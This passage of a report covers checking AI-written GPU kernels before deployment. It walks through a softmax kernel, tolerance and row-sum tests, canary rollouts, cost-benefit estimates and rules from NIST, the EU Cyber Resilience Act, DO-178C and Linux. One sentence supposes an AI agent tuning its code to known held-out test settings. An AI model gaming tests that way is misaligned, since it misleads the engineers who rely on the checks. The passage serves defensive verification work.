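The tests need testing first. Shah and Shrestha keep 19 deliberately broken kernels that their checks must reject, and correct code that the checks must accept. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement mistakes in 19 experiments, and running a known-good kernel through the whole process exposed four of them. A failed test should stop the release, but the fault may be in the test. In a separate case, three correct convolutions appeared to be off by 140% because the reference and the new code had received different random weights.

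For the softmax kernel, a fixed tolerance is a poor choice because most of the probabilities are tiny. Agarwal and colleagues instead require

‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ < 0.02

where *y* is the correct output, *ŷ* is the kernel's output and ‖*y*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A kernel that returns only zeros scores 1, which is 50 times the limit. They set the limit for bf16, so a kernel with fp32 outputs should meet a tighter one.

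This check would catch the padding mistake from Sarkar's experiments at the server's real width. Triton needs a block of 65,536 places for a row of 50,257, which leaves 15,279 spare. If the kernel fills the spare places with 0 instead of minus infinity, each adds 1 to the total. With typical random scores (a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the total is then about 98,100 instead of 82,900. This makes every probability 15.6% too low, almost eight times the limit.

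The row's probabilities would add up to 0.844 instead of 1. A common way to pick a token is to draw a random number between 0 and 1, then add up the probabilities until the total reaches that number. With this kernel, the server would reach the end of the row without picking a token in 15.6% of draws. Checking that each row adds up to 1 takes almost no compute and catches the mistake immediately.

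For the repeat test, the team runs the same input five times and compares the outputs bit by bit. It also keeps the first output and checks that later calls haven't overwritten it. Softmax can add its numbers in a fixed order, so it's reasonable to require identical outputs. For kernels whose threads add to a total in any order, the contract might allow small differences, but engineers would then find it harder to reproduce a customer's problem.

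The team then runs the code under NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, using the shapes in the contract. A race condition should stop the release even if, like the one in llm.c, it doesn't change the output.

### Proof and audit

LARK has proved a repaired version of the llm.c softmax kernel equivalent to its reference, but it rejects kernels that use bf16. The team could prove an fp32 version and use that if it is fast enough. Otherwise, it could try to prove only that the kernel stays within its memory and has no races. A proof attempt that runs out of budget needn't stop this release, since it doesn't show that anything is wrong. For a medical device, a missing proof might be reason enough to keep the old kernel.

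The auditor checks what customers can control. On many servers, customers can set the "temperature", a number the server divides the scores by before applying softmax. If a customer sends an extremely small value, some scores can overflow to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. The server should reject such values before they reach the kernel. The auditor also checks whether a customer can cause a batch to exceed 256 rows, or make the row count differ from the one the server reserved memory for.

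### The whole server and live traffic

Only a fifth of the kernel sets that Oliaro and colleagues installed in whole models ran correctly without changes, so passing every earlier step isn't enough. To judge whether a language model's answers had become worse, they gave both versions of the model the same text and counted how often their top choices for the next token differed. Comparing finished answers doesn't work well, because one small rounding difference can change a token and everything after it.

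Even two runs of the old kernels can disagree slightly, for example after a fresh compilation. Oliaro and colleagues measure this normal disagreement and derive a limit *g* from it. If the new version disagrees on a share *d* of tokens, its score is 1 when *d* is at most *g* and 0 when *d* is at least 0.5. In between, the score is

(0.5 − *d*) / (0.5 − *g*)

A model passes if its average score is at least 0.9. If *g* is 2% and every request has the same *d*, the new version can disagree on up to 6.8% of tokens and still pass. This threshold may be fine for comparing AI agents, but it is lenient for a company replacing a kernel that already works. The company could reasonably require *d* to stay at or below *g*.

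This test would miss the padding mistake. Lowering every probability by 15.6% leaves the most likely token unchanged, so *d* would be 0. The team therefore also has to test the server with random sampling, which is how customers use it.

The last step is a gradual release. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends "canaries", in which a small part of the system gets an update first, and reliable ways to return to the last working version.

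The softmax kernel might first handle 1% of traffic, or 100,000 launches a day on a server with ten million. If a race corrupts one launch in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad result in three days is 95%. But wrong softmax outputs don't crash anything, so the team has to run the old kernel on the same inputs and compare the results. If they differ by more than the contract's limit, the server should switch back to the old kernel automatically.

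The old kernel must remain safe to use too. Booth and colleagues also recommend preventing unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions, since an attacker could trigger the fallback to bring back a known flaw.

### How much checking is enough?

Here is an invented example. The softmax kernel saves $100,000 a year, has an 8.7% chance of a hidden defect and would cost $2 million if it failed. The 8.7% is the share of accepted kernels in Shah and Shrestha's audit with a fault at any tolerance, leaving out the check for NaNs and infinities. If every hidden defect causes a failure within the year, the expected result without further checks is

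$100,000 − 0.087 × $2,000,000 = −$74,000

Now suppose that a $20,000 check catches 90% of defects and that repairs are free. The chance of a remaining defect falls to 0.87%, so the expected result is

$100,000 − $20,000 − 0.0087 × $2,000,000 = $62,600

The check turns an expected loss into a gain. With the same defect rate but different stakes, also invented, the best choice changes.

| | Prototype | Model server | Medical device |
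|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $2,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a failure | $5,000 | $2 million | $50 million |
| Expected result without the check | $1,565 | −$74,000 | −$4.25 million |
| Expected result with the check | about −$18,000 | $62,600 | −$355,000 |

For the prototype, the full check takes far more work than it could save. A few quick tests on awkward shapes are enough, provided nobody later moves the prototype into a product without running the full check.

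For the medical device, even the 90% check leaves an expected loss. A $60,000 programme that caught 99.9% of defects would give an expected gain of $35,650, but that rate would be hard to demonstrate. Money is also a poor measure of harm to a patient. Unless the extra speed helps patients, the manufacturer should keep the old kernel.

The server result depends heavily on the assumption that every defect causes a failure. If only one defect in ten did, the unchecked kernel would have an expected gain of $82,600, and the check would prevent $15,660 of expected losses, less than its $20,000 price. The contract and the threat model are therefore important in deciding how much to spend on checks. A wrong result for a shape that the server never uses won't cause a failure, but an error that a customer can trigger at will almost certainly will eventually.

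False alarms also reduce the expected gain, so a stricter check is not always better. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 37% of good kernels, as the audit by Li and colleagues did, and the team discards every rejected kernel instead of repairing it. The expected gain then falls from $62,600 to about $21,000.

### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

An AI model can write a kernel in minutes, but the checks may take engineers days, and careful reading takes even longer. If each new kernel needs a $20,000 check, many small speedups won't be worth the cost.

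Much of that cost is for work the team can reuse. Suppose $18,000 of the $20,000 pays for the contract, the reference and the test programs, and $2,000 pays for running them and examining the results. If the team checks 20 versions of the softmax kernel over several years, the average cost is

($18,000 + 20 × $2,000) / 20 = $2,900

Shah and Shrestha's audit of thousands of kernels shows that reusing checks can work on a large scale. Their code is public, so another team could start from it.

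Reuse has limits. An auditor has to trace untrusted input again when the server changes, and a kernel for a different operation needs its own contract. The team should also draw new held-out settings for the final check, in case an AI agent has tuned its code to the old ones. The objection still holds for kernels that save very little. A team should use those only in low-risk work or not deploy them.

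### What rules and standards require

NIST's framework is the main US guidance on secure software development, and private companies can follow it voluntarily. Booth and colleagues tell organisations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility when choosing practices, and they suggest formal proofs particularly for high-risk code. They also want developers to review their own code, but only in addition to reviews by other people or tools. The same principle is sensible when an AI model reviews its own work. NIST planned to finish the new version of the framework by March 2026.

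NIST also has a supplement for AI developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Its practices "do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code", because NIST assumes that developers should evaluate all code before use.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law for hardware and software products with digital elements sold in the EU, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to list their products' software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security (quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*). These duties apply whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

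Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A team can meet these deadlines more easily if it knows which products contain which kernel. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

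The Act may not cover the softmax kernel. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Act covers remote data processing only where it supports a product's functions. A server behind a phone's built-in assistant could therefore fall under the Act, while one that only serves a website might not. A manufacturer that builds an open-source kernel into its product must exercise due diligence, even if volunteers published the kernel for free.

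The European Union (2024) exempted medical devices and certified aviation products from the Act because they have their own rules. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires more checking the more harm a failure could do. It has 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, 26 for Level D, and none for Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety.

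At Level A, DO-178C requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line writes a number only when an index is in range and a token is allowed, one test must block the write with only the index out of range, and another with only the token disallowed. These tests may not expose the padding mistake, because every line could run correctly at a width of 65,536. DO-178C also requires tests derived from the software's requirements, which should include the width the server actually uses.

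The standard dates from 2011, before AI models could write useful code, but it has a rule for tools that generate software. A team that wants to skip a check because it trusts the tool must qualify the tool by collecting evidence that the tool is reliable enough. That would be very hard for a language model whose output varies from run to run, so in practice AI-written aircraft code needs the same checks as code written by hand.

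The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has special rules for AI-written changes. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model.

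These rules came out of a 2025 meeting of Linux maintainers, where developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin promised to write the policy down but didn't commit to enforcing it. A reviewer can't easily tell whether someone read the code before signing. But the rule discourages enormous AI-written changes, because a person who submitted a million lines would be taking responsibility for code that would take months to read.
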